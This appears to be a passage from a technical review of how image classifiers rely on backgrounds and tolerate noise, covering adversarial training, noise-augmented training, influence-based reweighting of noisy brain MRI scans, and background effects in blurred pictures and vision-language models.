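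They then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten with an ℓ2 limit and ten with an ℓ∞ limit, with standard networks. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger background gap than the standard networks. As a share of accuracy on Mixed-Same, the gap was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attacks and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, with only the last layer retrained, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the standard network.

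The results for ℓ2 training are convincing, but lower accuracy may explain part of them. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, and in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, less accurate networks tended to have larger gaps. Moayeri and colleagues address this by dividing accuracy on altered pictures by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet, where the usual backgrounds are missing. They attribute the difference to background reliance. But ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and viewpoint, and Borji's crops show how much the clutter matters, so the lower ratio could have other causes.

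In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested the effect in reverse by tinting the pictures in CIFAR-10. They made most pictures from five of the classes slightly redder and most from the other five slightly greener. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. The tint raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it did on clean pictures, so a spurious cue can protect a network when the attacker can't easily change the cue.

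This is consistent with the higher accuracy under attack that Ryali and colleagues got by reducing background reliance. Their attack, FGSM, limits the change to each pixel separately, which is the ℓ∞ case in which a second cue gives no protection. A network that ignores the background also leaves the attacker fewer useful pixels. But their best network, trained by BYOL with grey backgrounds and the better masks, was right only 13.7% of the time under this one-step attack, so none of their networks was robust in practice. A stronger, multi-step attack might remove the gain.

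### Training on noisy pictures

Adding noise to the training pictures is a more direct way to make a network robust to noise than swapping backgrounds. Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, found that well-tuned random noise in training improved accuracy on noisy pictures and on types of corruption that the network had not trained on. But adding noise leaves every dog on its original background, so it doesn't teach the network to ignore the sea.

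In a linear model it can do the reverse. Suppose that the object feature always gives the right label (+1 or −1) and the background feature matches it 95% of the time. Least squares gives the object a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Adding noise with variance s² to both features during training changes the average loss to

average loss = mean squared error on clean data + s² · (sum of squared weights).

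The extra term is again a penalty that favours spreading the weight. With s = 1, the weights become 0.37 for the object and 0.28 for the background. The new model misclassifies 8.1% of noisy test pictures when the background matches and 42.3% when it doesn't, while the old model misclassifies 15.9% in both cases.

Swapping the backgrounds as well prevents this. If the background matches only half the time in training, the noise-trained weights are 0.5 for the object and 0 for the background, and the error rate is 15.9% whatever the background. Deep networks may not behave like this two-feature model, but the result is a reason to measure the background gap again after training on noise.

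### Influence scores and noisy brain scans

Influence functions can also help when the training images themselves are noisy. Van, Carey and Wu (2024), in *Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI*, trained a small convolutional network to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They added either Gaussian or Rician noise (the latter doesn't average out to zero) to every training scan. They kept the validation scans, which came from 5% of the patients, clean.

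Both methods train the network for 10 epochs, compute influence scores, and then train for 30 more. To save time, they compute the scores from the last layer only. The reweighting method estimates how each training scan affects the loss on the clean validation scans and turns the estimates into weights between 1 and 2. The perturbation method picks the 10% of training scans that seem to do the most harm. It then uses Koh and Liang's formula for altering a training image to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that should lower the validation loss.

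The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Method | Gaussian noise in training, clean test scans | Rician noise in training, clean test scans | Gaussian noise in training, half the test scans noisy | Rician noise in training, half the test scans noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8 ± 0.8 | 86.5 ± 3.4 | 88.9 ± 0.9 | 88.4 ± 2.4 |
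| Adversarial training | 88.4 ± 1.5 | 86.9 ± 1.6 | 89.0 ± 0.9 | 89.0 ± 0.5 |
| Removing the noise first | 88.1 ± 1.7 | 83.9 ± 2.5 | 89.1 ± 1.7 | 86.8 ± 1.8 |
| Influence-based reweighting | 88.8 ± 1.8 | 88.1 ± 2.3 | 89.2 ± 1.1 | 89.5 ± 1.8 |
| Influence-based perturbation | 89.5 ± 2.6 | 89.5 ± 1.5 | 90.7 ± 1.6 | 90.5 ± 1.2 |

Reweighting gained 0.3 to 1.6 points over standard training, and perturbation gained 1.8 to 3.0. The runs differed from each other by about as much, so the evidence for reweighting is weak and the evidence for perturbation is only somewhat better.

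The reweighting rule is also odd because it gives the largest weights to the scans that the influence function marks as harmful, although the formula predicts that this will raise the validation loss. Van and colleagues argue that training should put more emphasis on these scans. GSR, the reweighting method for Waterbirds, gives harmful images less weight. The perturbation method follows the formula, and it had the higher accuracy in all four comparisons.

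Van and colleagues conclude that their methods need no additional clean images, but the influence scores depend on a clean validation set. It would have been useful to compare their methods with standard training that included the validation scans in the training set. They show examples in which the pixel changes are strongest around the tumour and the area around the brain gets darker, which might mean that the network relies less on the background. They did not measure that reliance, so the study is evidence about noisy training data but not about whether relying less on the background makes a model robust to noise.

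### The background's effect in blurred pictures

Damage to a picture can also change how strongly the background affects the score. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) edited the backgrounds of pet photographs and traced the effect through the last layer of a ResNet-18. Some of the features entering that layer count in favour of the predicted class and some count against it, so a new background can push the score both ways at once. If P and N are the total pushes through the two groups of features, the ratio

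(P + N)² / (P² + N²)

is below 1 when they partly cancel and above 1 when they reinforce each other.

Blurring the pictures lowered this ratio from 0.906 to 0.619, so the two pushes cancelled more completely. But both pushes can grow while they cancel, so a lower ratio can make the network seem better at disregarding the background even when the combined background signal is stronger. That signal, which Shu measures as an energy, rose by about 60%, from 0.00351 to 0.00559, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%.

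This fits the idea that the background matters more when the animal is hard to see, but it doesn't prove that the background caused the errors. Blur also removes the details that distinguish one pet from another, so accuracy might have collapsed even on a plain background. Replacing the backgrounds of the blurred pictures and counting how many labels change would help to separate the effect of the background from the effect of lost detail.

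### Measuring noise tolerance after a repair

The choice of test set can determine whether a repair seems to help with noise. The two classifiers from the first calculation show this at a noise level of 1. If the background matches the animal in 95% of the test pictures, the classifier that averages both cues misclassifies 10.0% of them, and the one that uses only the object misclassifies 15.9%. If the test set is split evenly between matching and mismatched backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, the error rate rises to 28.9% for averaging but stays at 15.9% for the object alone.

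It is therefore better to add noise to each combination of object and background and report the accuracies separately, which also helps explain any loss of accuracy. If a repaired network is worse than the original on noisy images of dogs by the sea but better on noisy images of dogs indoors, it has probably just lost a useful cue. If it is worse on both, it may have trouble finding the dog in the noise, as Ryali and colleagues suggest. Adding noise only to the object or only to the background, as in the RIVAL10 tests, would narrow down the cause further.

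Models that answer in words need one more check, because a wrong answer may not come from how the model processes the image. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several such models with the predictions of a simple linear classifier given their internal features. Using features from the image-processing part of LLaVA-NEXT, a 2024 model, the classifier identified the breed in 90.4% of dog photographs. The model itself, choosing from a list of breeds, was right 31.0% of the time. A version with a much larger language model reached 49.4%, although its image features were only about as good as the smaller version's.

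Chandhok and colleagues blame the training that connects the image features to the language model, in which only 0.17% of the examples were about dog breeds. If such a model misnames a dog in a grainy photograph, the noise may not be the cause. Running the linear classifier on clean and noisy copies of the same photographs would show how much information about the dog the noise destroyed.
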